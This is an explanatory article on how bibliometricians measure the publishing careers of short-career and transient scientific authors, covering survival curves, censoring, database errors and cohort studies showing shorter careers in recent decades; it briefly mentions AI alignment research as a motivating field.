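# Short-career authors in science: how common they are, what their turnover does to knowledge, and what it means for AI alignment research

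## What is a short-career author, and how is a scientific career measured?

A short-career author is a researcher whose first and last scientific publications are only a few years apart. In the extreme case, a transient author has only one publication in the data under study. Some are doctoral students who publish part of a thesis and then take a job outside research; others are clinicians or engineers who join one project. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, have counted such authors since the 1970s because a field's supply of experienced researchers depends on how many newcomers stay. How many stay is now also a question in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many people enter that field through fellowships lasting a few months.

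### From papers to careers

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of scientists' jobs, but there are worldwide records of their papers, chiefly in Scopus (owned by the publisher Elsevier), Web of Science (owned by the data company Clarivate) and OpenAlex, which is free to use. Each record gives a paper's year, its authors' names and their institutions. Names alone do not identify people, so software groups papers that seem to belong to one person, using clues such as institution and co-authors, and gives each group an author identifier. The papers under one identifier, in order of date, make up a publishing career. For *Survivors in science* (2025), the Polish researchers Marek Kwiek and Lukasz Szymula found the first and last publication year for each of 49.6 million Scopus identifiers.

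Those two dates only approximate the start and end of a career. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics*, for example, treats the first recorded paper as the start, and assumes that an author is a postdoctoral researcher five years later and has a permanent post after ten. But when Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016) matched people who earned doctorates between 1951 and 2010 to their papers, in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, they found that the median first publication had shifted from after the PhD to several years before it in most of the five fields they studied. So five years after a first paper, a recent researcher might have only just finished the doctorate, while one from an earlier generation might be well past it.

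### One cohort, followed for ten years

A cohort is all the authors whose first publication falls in the same year. For example, a hypothetical cohort might have 1,000 authors who first published in 2010, with data running to the end of 2020. Career age is the number of years since an author's first publication, so everyone in this cohort reaches career age 5 in 2015. An author "stops" in the year after their last paper.

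| Year | Career age | Still publishing at the start | Stop this year | Hazard | Share of cohort left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 70% |
| 2012 | 2 | 700 | 140 | 20% | 56% |
| 2013 | 3 | 560 | 60 | 11% | 50% |
| 2014 | 4 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 45% |
| 2015 | 5 | 450 | 36 | 8% | 41% |
| 2016 | 6 | 414 | 29 | 7% | 39% |
| 2017 | 7 | 385 | 23 | 6% | 36% |
| 2018 | 8 | 362 | 18 | 5% | 34% |

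The hazard is the chance that an author still publishing stops in a given year. In 2012 it was 140 out of 700, or 20%. Plotting the last column gives the survival curve. Multiplying the yearly chances of staying gives the same result (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.89 is about 0.50), and statisticians call a curve built this way a Kaplan–Meier estimate. The cohort half-life, the time until half the cohort has stopped, is three years. It is a poor guide to how long the remaining authors will keep publishing, since an author still publishing at the start of 2018 had only a 5% chance of stopping that year.

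The table ends in 2018 because of censoring, which means that authors active near the end of the data may or may not publish again. Here 344 authors have a paper dated 2018, 2019 or 2020. Suppose that 40 of them last published in 2018 and 70 in 2019. Counting them all as exits would put the hazard at 12% in 2019 and 23% in 2020. This apparent surge in exits would be caused largely by the data ending, since some of those authors are only between papers.

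Researchers therefore wait before they count a career as over. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, had data to 2022 and counted an author as having left only if the last paper dated from 2018 or earlier. Zhao, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology*, required five years without a paper. They also excluded anyone whose first indexed paper came before 2000, because Scopus coverage is reliable only from 1996 and an established researcher with missing early papers could be mistaken for a newcomer. Nakajima and Mizuno (2025), in *Researcher Population Pyramids*, avoided the wait by setting a maximum gap between papers for each country and gender and treating an author as active until the gap exceeded it.

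Researchers have to decide how long to wait after an author's last paper before counting that author as having stopped publishing. Kwiek and Szymula's *Survivors in science* reports that about 87% of men and 84% of women in the 2000 cohort typically published every year, and that only about 2% had a typical break of four years. These figures are more reassuring for regular authors than for occasional ones, because nobody can measure a break until the author publishes again.

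The choice of whom to include can matter more than any of this. Kwiek and Szymula left out everyone with a single paper, as did Zhao and colleagues, which removes transient authors altogether. Suppose 280 of the 300 people who stopped in 2011 had only one paper. Excluding them shrinks the invented cohort to 720 and raises its half-life from three years to eight.

Real curves differ just as widely. Kwiek and Szymula found about 70% of their 2000 cohort still publishing after five years. Tancer Verboten and Korošak (2025), in *Resilience and Volatility in Academic Publishing*, found about 20% at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. They counted everyone who had published under the university's name, and authors who moved to another university dropped out of their data.

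### When one person becomes two

Author splitting is a database error that records one person as several authors. For example, a member of the 2010 cohort might change university in 2013 and publish until 2018. If the database creates a new identifier after the move, it records one eight-year career as two shorter ones and wrongly counts the researcher as a newcomer in the 2013 cohort.

Databases often split one researcher's work across several identifiers. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) compared OpenAlex with Dimensions, a rival database, across 30 institutions. Even after excluding identifiers with a single publication, it found that 32.8% of researchers were split in OpenAlex and 18.7% in Dimensions. The apparent share of transient authors also depends on the database. In OpenAlex, 56.3% of identifiers for journal authors have only one publication, compared with 16.7% in Dimensions.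 Much of that gap arises because OpenAlex gives an identifier to every author of every work.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found one researcher, Lijun Sun, split across five OpenAlex identifiers. It estimated that the remaining splits it had audited could change its map of collaborations by at most 0.15%. Splits can distort career lengths more, because each fragment can look like a complete short career. Databases also merge different people into one record, which can create a falsely long career. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) describes three unrelated sets of institutions under the name "zhang, zhiguo", probably belonging to three people. Splitting can also distort trends in career length if it has become more or less common over time.

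### Stopping publishing, leaving academia, leaving science

Publication records can show that someone has stopped publishing, but not whether that person has left academia (a job at a university or similar institution) or science (scientific work of any kind). A lecturer who gives up research for teaching stops publishing but stays in academia. A chemist who moves to a company that keeps its results secret leaves academia but still does science. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that they study publishing careers and that their count leaves out refereeing, mentoring and most work in languages other than English, but they still call stopping publishing "leaving science".

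Press coverage blurred the distinction further. The Center for Public Policy Studies, Kwiek's own institute, lists a *Nature* headline in which nearly half of researchers "quit science within a decade"; Technology Networks described the same people as "leaving academia". An earlier study by the information scientist Staša Milojević and colleagues (2018) followed authors in astronomy, ecology and robotics journals worldwide, but Times Higher Education's *Half of US scientists drop out of academia within five years* (2018) described them as American academics.

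Employment and authorship can even move in opposite directions. Tancer Verboten and Korošak found that Maribor's research staff shrank during the austerity years after the 2008 financial crisis while the number of people publishing under its name kept rising. They point to doctoral students, project funding and international collaboration as explanations.

The 2018 study also started a dispute over its wording. Its subtitle was "the rise of the temporary workforce", and it sorted authors with more than one paper into junior, early-career and mid-career "dropouts" and "full-career scientists", who had published for more than 20 years. Shane Hanlon, who ran a science-communication programme at the American Geophysical Union, objected in a blog post, *Scientists who leave academia aren’t dropouts. They’re scientists* (2018). Hanlon had moved from research into policy and then communication,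 and regarded all of it as a scientific career. Hanlon asked writers to avoid "temporary workforce", "dropout" and even "survivability", a word taken from the statistical method, but did not contest the finding that fewer scientists were staying in research.

In *Reply to Hanlon* (2019), Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh answered that they had chosen one definition among several. The United States has about 6 million scientists and engineers if they are counted by occupation and about 23 million if they are counted by degree. The three instead counted people who contribute to the journal literature, which includes government and industry scientists who publish and excludes graduates who do not. They did not claim that only publishing authors are scientists. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but hardly of the word "dropout", which implies a failure that publication dates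 cannot reveal. Hanlon's point also limits what one can conclude from a survival curve, which does not distinguish an ecologist who leaves to run a conservation programme from one who leaves to sell insurance.

### Price and Gürsey's 506 authors

Derek de Solla Price and Suha Gürsey of Yale University introduced the word "transient" long before this dispute, in *Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship*, which appeared in 1975 and which later writers often date to 1976. Processing the whole *Science Citation Index* would have cost too much, so they looked up only the names from "Pah A" to "Palecek M" in the annual author indexes for 1964 to 1970. They first checked that this range contained no common surname that could make several people look like one author. The range held about 0.22% of all authors and yielded 506 names, 96 of them in the 1964 index and 187 in the 1970 index.

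They defined a transient as a name that appeared in only one annual index. A transient could therefore have more than one paper in that year, but the average was only 1.1 authorships. Because the indexes covered all fields, a scientist who changed subject but kept publishing did not count as a transient.

They began with 1967, the middle year, which let them look three years back and three years forward. Then they adjusted the figures to produce a general model.

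| Group | Meaning | Share of 1967 authors | Share in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transients | publish in this year only | 25% | 22% |
| Recruits | begin this year and continue | 20% | 11% |
| Continuants | began before this year | 55% | 67% |
| Terminators (among the continuants) | publish for the last time this year | 10% | 4% |

The first adjustment was for the roughly 6% of authors who published again after a gap too long to detect in a three-year window. Price and Gürsey did not know which groups these authors belonged to, so they tried four ways of reassigning them. This gave estimates of between 19% and 25% for the share of transients, and they took the average, 22%.

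The other changes have less evidence behind them. The paper assumes a 4% termination rate, half from death and retirement and half from moves into teaching, administration and other posts, but acknowledges that it has no data for the second half. It also assumes that authorship was growing by 7% a year, rather than the 10% in its sample, because the index had been adding journals. These assumptions reduced the recruits to 11% and produced the paper's best-known result, that two-thirds of newcomers are transients (22 out of 33). The unadjusted count for 1967 gives 25 out of 45, or 56%.

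In the model, each continuant had a two-thirds chance of publishing in a given year, which implied that for every 100 authors in an annual index, another 33 were active but did not publish that year. At those odds, about six people should have appeared in all seven indexes, but 19 did, so Price and Gürsey added a core of continuants, about 20% of each year's authors, who publish every year. They also argued, from the known distribution of papers per author, that the longer someone has been in research, the more additional time they can be expected to stay. On this view, the hazard is highest at the start and keeps falling.

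Over the full seven years, 281 of the 506 authors (56%) were transients, compared with 22% in a single year. The share rises over longer periods because each year brings new transients, while a continuant counts only once however often the name recurs. Suppose each annual index lists 22 new transients and the same 78 other people. Seven indexes together then contain 154 transients and 78 others, so the transient share rises from 22% to 66%. The observed share was lower partly because real continuants come and go, which adds to their number over seven years. Any statement of the percentage of authors who are transient therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

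The count also depends on where the window starts and ends. Of the 281 transients, 25 appeared only in 1964 and may have published before the record began, while 59 appeared only in 1970 and may have published after it closed. If all 84 had published outside the window, 197 transients would remain, or 39% of the sample, and a few of those may have been authors with long gaps between papers.

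## Have scientists' publishing careers become shorter?

Price and Gürsey had only seven years of indexes, too few to tell whether careers were getting longer or shorter. Later researchers could compare cohorts that started decades apart. In the main comparisons, recent entrants stop publishing sooner than earlier ones did, but estimates of how much sooner vary. The most quoted result is a fall in the cohort half-life from 35 years to five, but it comes from three fields and a limited set of journals. Broader data, covering the sciences and medicine in 38 countries over a shorter period, show the half-life falling from 11 years for people who first published in 2000 to eight years for those who did so in 2010.

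### Astronomy, ecology and robotics since the 1960s

Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, in *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018), used Web of Science records to follow authors in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. They defined each field by a list of its core journals. The sample contained 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics, according to *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*, a news release from Walsh's university, Georgia Tech.

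The length of each career also depends only on papers in the core journals. An ecologist who published in them until 2003 and then spent 20 years publishing in forestry journals outside the list would count as having left after 2003. This half-life therefore measures how long people keep publishing in the main journals of their field, which can be much shorter than the time they keep publishing at all.

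Milojević and colleagues sorted authors into five classes: transients, three groups of "dropouts", and the full-career scientists at issue in the dispute with Hanlon. The share of entrants who reached a full career fell in all three fields. It took 35 years for half of a 1960s cohort to leave, but only five for half of a 2010s cohort. Fryling reported in *New Study*, written for Indiana University, where Milojević and Radicchi worked, that robotics had the highest rate of leaving and astronomy the lowest. The five-year figure is the most open to censoring, because people who entered in the 2010s had been publishing for only a few years when the study appeared.

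In their reply to Hanlon, Milojević and colleagues repeated the analysis with all biology journals to test whether the result depended on the short list of ecology journals. The half-life fell from over 30 years for the 1981 cohort to about 10 years for the 2001 cohort. This is better evidence than the ecology result, because a biologist who changes speciality usually stays in the data. It also suggests that much of the fall happened within 20 years.

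The other main finding is that the share of supporting authors, who never led a publication, rose from 25% to 60% between the 1960s and the 2010s. Georgia Tech described this as a share of the authors publishing in the three fields, but a chart caption that Fryling reproduced describes it as a share of each entering cohort. If it is a share of each cohort and supporting authors leave early, they would make up less than 60% of the people active in any one year. Shorter careers would also produce more supporting authors even if teams divided their work as before, because somebody who stops after three years has had little time to lead a paper.

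### Do authors with one paper count towards the half-life?

Leaving out transient authors can more than double a half-life, as it did in the invented cohort of 1,000 authors, so it matters whether the 35-year and five-year figures include them.

Milojević and colleagues' cohorts almost certainly exclude transients, authors whose papers all fall within a single year. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, a study of theoretical physicists, excluded such authors and described this as consistent with Milojević and colleagues' approach. That evidence is indirect, but the 35-year half-life supports the same conclusion. In Price and Gürsey's raw count for 1967, 56% of newcomers appeared in that year's index and in no other. A cohort with that many transients would lose more than half its members after the first year, so its half-life could not be 35 years.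 Transients may have been rarer in the core journals of astronomy and ecology than in science as a whole, but half a cohort can last 35 years only if very few of its members leave at the start.

So the five-year half-life describes only people who had published more than once. Counting everyone who appeared on a paper in those journals would lower the half-life for both the 1960s and the 2010s.

### The hazard behind a half-life

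Milojević and colleagues also fitted a survival model, and reported that a "relatively simple" hazard function reproduced the way cohorts shrank. A hazard function gives the chance, at each career age, that an author who is still publishing will stop. In the simplest case, this chance is a constant, h, and the half-life n satisfies (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.5. On that assumption, the fall in half-life from 35 years to five means that the share of remaining authors who leave each year rose from about 2% (one in 50) to about 13% (one in eight).

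The rate at which scientists stop publishing varies with career age, so a constant rate is only a rough guide. Kwiek and Szymula provide the best published yearly counts showing how it varies.

### The 2000 and 2010 cohorts in 38 countries

In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula compared 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 with 232,843 who first published in 2010. The scientists worked in 16 disciplines across science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. All were from countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China. Kwiek and Szymula included only scientists who had at least two articles or conference papers and whose country, discipline and gender they could assign. They inferred gender from names with a commercial program.

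This design avoids the main weakness of the core-journal method. Kwiek and Szymula took each person's first and last paper from the whole of Scopus, so they did not count a change of journal or even discipline as the end of a career. The results below add together their separate counts for men and women.

| Years since first paper | Still publishing, 2000 cohort | Still publishing, 2010 cohort | Hazard that year, 2000 cohort | Hazard that year, 2010 cohort |
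|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 81% | 77% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 61% | 52% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 55% | 42% | 5.4% | 10.7% |

The cohorts lost almost the same share of their members in the first year, but the 2000 cohort fell below half its original size in its eleventh year and the 2010 cohort in its eighth. Eight years is still longer than the five-year half-life that Milojević and colleagues found for the 2010s. Their use of core journals and their choice of fields probably account for part of the difference.

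The cohorts' hazards, or yearly chances of stopping, differ even more than their survival shares. In the 2000 cohort, the chance of stopping peaked in the third year and then fell, much as Price and Gürsey had argued it should. In the 2010 cohort, it reached 9% to 10% in the second year and stayed there, so a scientist who had published for eight years was about as likely to stop as one who had published for two. These figures come from Kwiek and Szymula's yearly counts; their smoothed curve for the 2010 cohort instead peaks around the sixth year and then declines.

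The 2010 cohort's hazard in its last few years may be overstated, however. The 2000 cohort's hazard also rose late in the data, from 4.5% in 2012 to 7.2% in 2019. The two groups were at very different career ages, so a rise in the same calendar years suggests a shared cause. Conditions may have worsened for everyone, but the more likely cause is that the data end in 2022. Some people who last published in 2017 or 2018 were probably between papers and would publish again later.

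A rough correction is to assume that the 2010 cohort's dropout rate fell after the sixth year in the same proportion as the 2000 cohort's. This raises the share of the 2010 cohort still publishing after nine years from 42% to about 45% and narrows the gap between the cohorts from 13 percentage points to 10. The five-year comparison is safer, because anyone who had stopped by then had gone at least eight years without a paper.

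The two-paper minimum also slightly raises the older cohort's share of long careers relative to the newer cohort's. Someone whose only two papers appeared in 2000 and 2013 counts as having a long career, but someone whose only two appeared in 2010 and 2023 is excluded, because the data end in 2022 and include only the first paper. Such long gaps seem to be rare, and neither problem looks large enough to remove the difference between the cohorts.

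The number of experienced scientists can grow even when the share who keep publishing falls. The 2010 cohort was 63% larger than the 2000 cohort, but the number still publishing after nine years was only about a quarter higher (about 97,700, compared with about 78,300).

### Men, women and disciplines

In the 2000 cohort, women stopped publishing sooner than men. Kwiek and Szymula found that 67.7% of women and 71.3% of men were still publishing after five years, 48.7% and 54.0% after ten, and 29.4% and 33.6% after 19. The gap had nearly closed in the 2010 cohort, with 41.4% of women and 42.4% of men still publishing after nine years, a difference of one percentage point compared with five in the 2000 cohort.

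The gap between men and women closed because men's careers shortened faster. Between the two cohorts, nine-year survival fell by 14 points among men and by 10 among women.

The combined figures also average over large differences between disciplines. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, which Scopus treats as one discipline, 58.3% of the women in the 2000 cohort had stopped publishing within ten years, compared with 48.6% of the men. In physics and astronomy, 47.9% of the women and 46.9% of the men had stopped. Mathematics and computer science resembled physics in having few women authors and nearly identical survival curves for men and women. In the 2010 cohort, the gap in biochemistry was smaller but still visible.

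Kwiek and Szymula's biochemistry figures for the 2000 cohort roughly match the biology result from Milojević and colleagues. About 53% of the biochemists, men and women combined, had stopped publishing after ten years, so the half-life was a little under ten years. Milojević and colleagues found a half-life of about ten years for biologists who started in 2001. They used a different database and followed people through biology journals only, so the agreement is fairly reassuring.

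In a separate paper on four life-science disciplines, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) wrote that women in biochemistry were 39.74% more likely than men to leave science by the end of the study. The biochemistry figures in *Quantifying attrition in science* don't support this. After 19 years, 76.6% of women and 67.3% of men had stopped publishing, which makes women about 14% more likely to leave. The 39.74% matches how much more likely men were to stay (32.7% against 23.4%). In the life-science paper, women's chance of still publishing after 15 years ranged from 27.6% in immunology and microbiology to 47.8% in agricultural and biological sciences, and men's was about a fifth higher.

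How long scientists keep publishing also varies by country. Kwiek and Szymula found that among women in medicine who started in 2000, 42% in Germany were still publishing ten years later, compared with 69% in Poland and 72% in Portugal. The gaps between Germany and the other two countries are larger than the fall between the two cohorts, so a worldwide trend doesn't reliably describe any one country.

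People with doctorates appear to keep publishing longer than authors in general. Berkes, Marion and colleagues studied 154,021 people who received a biomedical PhD between 1970 and 2013, to see whether early interdisciplinary work affected their careers. Among those whose early work was moderately interdisciplinary, it took more than 20 years for half to stop publishing, compared with about eight years among the most interdisciplinary 1%. The 20-year figure combines graduates from several decades, so it cannot show a trend, but it is about twice the half-life of the biology authors who started around 2000. Many of those biology authors may never have earned a PhD.

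### Physics from 1950 to 2010

Physicists noticed the pattern well before 2018. In *Publish or perish* (2006), Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst used INSPEC, a database of physics, electrical engineering and computing papers, with data on over 3 million authors between 1969 and 2004. For each cohort from 1975 to 1987, they counted the "long-life" scientists, those active for at least 18 years. The number of new authors grew every year but the number of long-life scientists hardly changed, so the long-life share kept falling.

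Fronczak and colleagues identified people by surname and initials alone, which merges different people who share them. Their later cohorts also had less time to qualify as long-life scientists. A scientist who started in 1975 could reach 18 years with a paper in any year from 1992 to 2004, while one who started in 1987 needed a paper in 2004. Fronczak and colleagues disregarded a drop in the number of long-life scientists in the 1980s for this reason. But the same effect lowers the share of long-life scientists, so that share probably fell less steeply than their data suggest.

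Sidelmann and Grimstrup covered a longer period and a narrower group than the 2018 study. They objected that it measured careers through core journals although the number of journals had grown greatly, and that it mixed theorists and experimenters, whose teams differ greatly in size. They therefore chose only theoretical high-energy physics, the mathematical study of fundamental particles and forces, and used OpenAlex to collect the complete publications of 30,149 authors. They counted only authors who published on one of the chosen topics within three years of their first paper on any subject, which excluded established researchers who moved into the field later.

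They counted a physicist as surviving if their last paper came at least 12 years after their first. They chose 12 years because people spend roughly that long competing for permanent posts, and reported that using eight or ten years made little difference to the trend. Their counts give the following survival rates for three overlapping groups of topics.

| First paper | Quantum electrodynamics | Quantum field theory, renormalization group, supersymmetry | String theory, quantum gravity |
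|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–54 | 89% | | |
| 1955–59 | 90% | | |
| 1960–64 | 86% | | |
| 1965–69 | 81% | | |
| 1970–74 | 77% | | |
| 1975–79 | 76% | 83% | |
| 1980–84 (to 1985 in the first column) | 73% | 77% | |
| 1985–89 | | 72% | 74% |
| 1990–94 | | 68% | 66% |
| 1995–99 | | 66% | 73% |
| 2000–04 | | 59% | 63% |
| 2005–10 | | 53% | 58% |

The decline was gradual and started early. Nearly all authors who started in the 1950s stayed active for more than a decade, but about a quarter of those who started on quantum electrodynamics in the 1970s had stopped within 12 years. In the 2000s, the share who stayed active fell below 50% in some single-year cohorts, but not in the five- and six-year groups. Sidelmann and Grimstrup therefore somewhat overstate both figures when they say that nearly all authors before the 1980s stayed active for more than a decade and that half or fewer did by the 2010s.

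The yearly chance of stopping publishing changed in the same way as in the OECD data. For quantum electrodynamics cohorts from 1950 to 1975, it settled below 2% after four to eight years. In string theory and quantum gravity, it peaked at 12% for the 2000 cohort, and it was still above 4% for the 2005 and 2010 cohorts after eight to 12 years. Sidelmann and Grimstrup saw no sign that it was settling at a constant level for people who started in 2000 or later.

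Sidelmann and Grimstrup describe their rates as upper bounds on survival, because a physicist who moved into another subject and kept publishing there counts as a survivor. Author splitting, which is common in OpenAlex, has the opposite effect and makes survival look lower than it is, but they corrected the data extensively and expected few errors to remain in such a small field. The rate for the most recent group is the least certain, because someone who started in 2010 needed a paper from 2022 or later to count as a survivor.

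Twelve-year survival takes a long time to observe, since nobody who first published in 2015 can reach it before 2027. Five-year survival can be measured sooner. With the four-year wait that Kwiek and Szymula used, records complete to the end of 2025 would cover everyone who started by 2017. Both their comparison and the survival rates for theoretical physics stop with people who started in 2010. Extending either trend in a straight line to people who started later would be unsafe, especially since censoring distorts the final years of both datasets most.

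### Can early output predict who stays?

Milojević and colleagues tested whether how much authors published early on, how often others cited that work, and how much they collaborated could predict how long they would keep publishing. None of the three measures reliably predicted an author's survival, although more productive beginners tended to last longer, and the association was statistically significant. According to Georgia Tech, survival among authors who led papers rose with the number of publications in their first five years, while nothing seemed to predict how long supporting authors would stay.

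A statistically significant association can still be a poor predictor of individual careers. Suppose that 45% of productive beginners and 40% of other beginners keep publishing for ten years. With 100,000 authors, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, but a prediction that a productive beginner will publish for ten years would still be wrong 55% of the time.

Sidelmann and Grimstrup reached a more optimistic conclusion. They repeatedly fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to 80% of their authors and tested it on the other 20%. In their more recent cohorts, rates of early publication and collaboration became reliable predictors of who would survive. The two rates are hard to separate because each co-authored paper adds to both. The correlation between them was above 0.8 in most cohorts of the two more recent samples.

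Sidelmann and Grimstrup's measure of early output covers too much of a career. They averaged survivors' output over the first 12 years and everyone else's over the whole career. A paper from a survivor's tenth year therefore helps to "predict" that the same person would reach the twelfth. By the tenth year, some survivors would have had permanent posts, which may have made it easier to publish and collaborate. This criticism does not contradict the weaker result from astronomy, ecology and robotics, where the productivity measure covered only the first five years. A fairer test would take physicists still publishing after three years and use only their papers from those years to predict who stayed.

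## Is the rise real, or does it reflect who is counted as an author?

Publishing careers can appear to shorten even if no researcher quits sooner than before. If author lists include more students, technicians and occasional collaborators than they used to, each new cohort will contain more people who were never likely to stay, so it will shrink faster. Studies of US doctorate recipients, of US authors in all fields and of computer scientists have found little or no shortening. But their data mostly end by 2010, so they cast more doubt on the decline reported for earlier decades than on the more recent one.

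### Counting people with doctorates

Waaijer and colleagues started from doctorate recipients rather than the names on papers. They took US dissertations in astrophysics, chemistry, economics, genetics and psychology from the ProQuest database and looked for each person's papers in Web of Science. To avoid merging people who shared a name, they kept only names that occurred once in ProQuest, included two or three initials and had a surname that was uncommon in Web of Science. This left 26% to 30% of the doctorate recipients in each field, and people of Chinese and Korean origin were underrepresented.

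They then measured how long each person kept publishing after the PhD, ignoring papers that followed a break of more than five years. Among those who published at all, about 40% in astrophysics and genetics published for more than 20 years, compared with about 20% in chemistry and 15% to 20% in psychology. The share hardly changed over time in these four fields, and it rose in economics. Careers of five years or less became slightly more common in every field except economics, but part of that increase comes from an unreliable starting point, because there were few doctorates in the early decades.

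The study covers doctorates from 1951 to 2010, but its publication data ended in 2015, so only people who graduated by the early 1980s could be followed for 30 years or close to it. Milojević and colleagues reported that the biology half-life fell between the 1981 and 2001 cohorts, mostly after the period covered by the study's evidence on long careers. The study's evidence on short careers extends to people who graduated in 2005.

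Leaving out people who never published may also have made careers look more stable. The share of doctorate recipients with at least one paper fell in astrophysics, economics and psychology and rose in genetics. If some people who would once have written a paper or two now write none, the remaining authors will be more committed on average.

Scientists now tend to publish their first paper before the PhD, and this shift has a larger effect on studies that start from papers. In chemistry, genetics and psychology, the median first paper came in the year of the PhD or the year after for people who graduated in the 1950s, and one or two years before the PhD for those who graduated in the 2000s. If 60 of 100 doctoral students leave research when they graduate and 40 stay for decades, the half-life of the publishing group is several decades when only the 40 publish. It drops to a few years when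 all 100 publish during the doctorate, although the same 60 people leave at the same time.

This could make careers look shorter, but there is limited evidence that it happened on a large scale among people who completed US doctorates. In three of the five fields, a smaller share of them became authors. Any large increase in brief authorship in those fields probably came from other people, such as students who never finished a doctorate, technicians, and researchers trained elsewhere.

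### Entry, exit and growth

In *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (2022), Boothby, Milojević and colleagues looked at everyone publishing in a given year instead of following one cohort. They used Web of Science records from 1980 to 2019 for about 3.5 million authors with at least 85% of their papers from the United States. They analysed only 1990 to 2010, which left at least nine years to see whether an author published again. They dropped authors with a single paper because the database often splits one person's papers between several author records.

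They found that the mix of career ages was nearly stable. Throughout the period, about half of all authors had a career age of five years or less, and about 35% had one of ten years or more. Career ages fell gradually in health research and rose in physics until about 2000.

To explain how a field can keep the same mix while people constantly come and go, Boothby and colleagues used two rates. The turnover rate, T, is the share of active authors who publish their last paper in a given year. The replacement rate, R, is the number of authors who enter divided by the number who leave. In a field of N authors, T × N people leave and R × T × N people enter, so the field's growth rate is

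growth = T × (R − 1).

The average turnover rate was 0.11 and the average replacement rate was 1.26, which gives growth of 0.11 × (1.26 − 1), or about 2.9% a year. The table applies the same formula to three fields.

| Field | Turnover rate | Replacement rate | Leavers per 1,000 authors | Entrants per 1,000 authors | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 0.11 | 1.26 | 110 | 139 | 2.9% |
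| Chemistry | 0.13 | 1.18 | 130 | 153 | 2.3% |
| Earth and space science | 0.07 | 1.48 | 70 | 104 | 3.4% |
| Health | 0.11 | 1.48 | 110 | 163 | 5.3% |

Chemistry and earth science grew at fairly similar rates, but chemistry lost nearly twice the share of its authors each year. It needed about 150 newcomers per 1,000 authors to grow by 2.3%, while earth science grew faster with about 100. A field's growth rate is therefore a poor guide to how long its members stay. Boothby and colleagues point out that high-turnover fields such as chemistry and engineering have strong ties to industry, where many people continue in research after they stop publishing.

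### Growth alone makes a field young

A field can also be full of newcomers without having high turnover. Suppose that the number of entrants grows by a fraction g each year and that a constant fraction h of authors leave each year, whatever their career age. Last year's entrants were a smaller group than this year's, by a factor of 1/(1 + g), and only a fraction 1 − h of them remain. Each career age therefore has (1 − h)/(1 + g) times as many people as the one before it. The share of authors in their first five years (career ages 0 to 4) is

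1 − [(1 − h)/(1 + g)]⁵.

With an exit rate of 10% a year, the formula gives the following results.

| Growth per year | Share in their first five years | Share with ten or more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 35% |
| 3% | 49% | 26% |
| 10% | 63% | 13% |
| 25% | 81% | 4% |

The half-life of a cohort is between six and seven years in every row. A newcomer to the field growing at 25% is therefore as likely to stay as a newcomer to the field that is not growing, although an observer in the growing field would meet few experienced colleagues and might conclude that people rarely stay. Asking people who have just left would not correct that impression, because with a constant exit rate 81% of them would also be in their first five years.

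Real fields have a larger share of experienced authors than the formula predicts. At 3% growth, the formula predicts that 26% of authors have ten or more years of experience, but Boothby and colleagues observed 35%. This is probably because exit rates fall with experience, as they also found.

Computer science shows how rapid growth raises the share of new authors. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, counted computer-science authors on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. The number of active authors grew roughly 19% a year, from about 156,000 in 2021 to about 309,000 in 2025. About two-thirds of the 2025 authors had posted their first computer-science paper there after 2021. With 19% growth and a 10% exit rate, the formula predicts almost exactly that share for authors in their first four years.

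The match is partly luck, because an author's first appearance on arXiv is often not the start of a career. Li and colleagues linked arXiv authors to other publication records and found that roughly three-quarters of those who first appeared there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Absence from arXiv is an equally poor sign that a career has ended. More than half of the 2021 authors posted no computer-science paper there in 2025, but about 37,000 of the 2025 authors had posted before 2021 and not in 2021.

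Cohort studies follow each year's entrants separately, so a large later cohort cannot change the survival curve of an earlier one. Although growth can make a field look young, it cannot by itself explain why the 2010 cohort stopped publishing sooner than the 2000 cohort.

Careers could have shortened even though Boothby and colleagues found a stable age mix, because slower growth can offset a higher exit rate. With an exit rate of 8% and growth of 5%, the formula puts 48% of authors in their first five years. With an exit rate of 10% and growth of 3%, the share is 49%, although the half-life falls from more than eight years to less than seven.

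Their direct measurements of turnover are better evidence. Turnover seems to have risen in the mid-1990s, peaked in 1997 and then fallen until 2010. This conflicts with the idea that US careers steadily shortened over those two decades. It is also hard to reconcile with the steep fall in the biology half-life, although that analysis was not limited to the United States.

Boothby and colleagues also simulated what would happen to a workforce of 1,000 if the rates of 1997 or 2010 continued for 50 years. Under the 2010 rates, fewer people left at first because turnover was lower, but eventually more people left each year than under the 1997 rates because the workforce had grown much larger. The number of leavers can therefore rise while any one author's chance of leaving falls.

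### Five decades of computer scientists

The most direct contrary result comes from a cohort study, *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015), which followed 1.3 million computer-science authors who published between 1960 and 2009. Unlike most of the studies that found a decline, it included people with only one paper.

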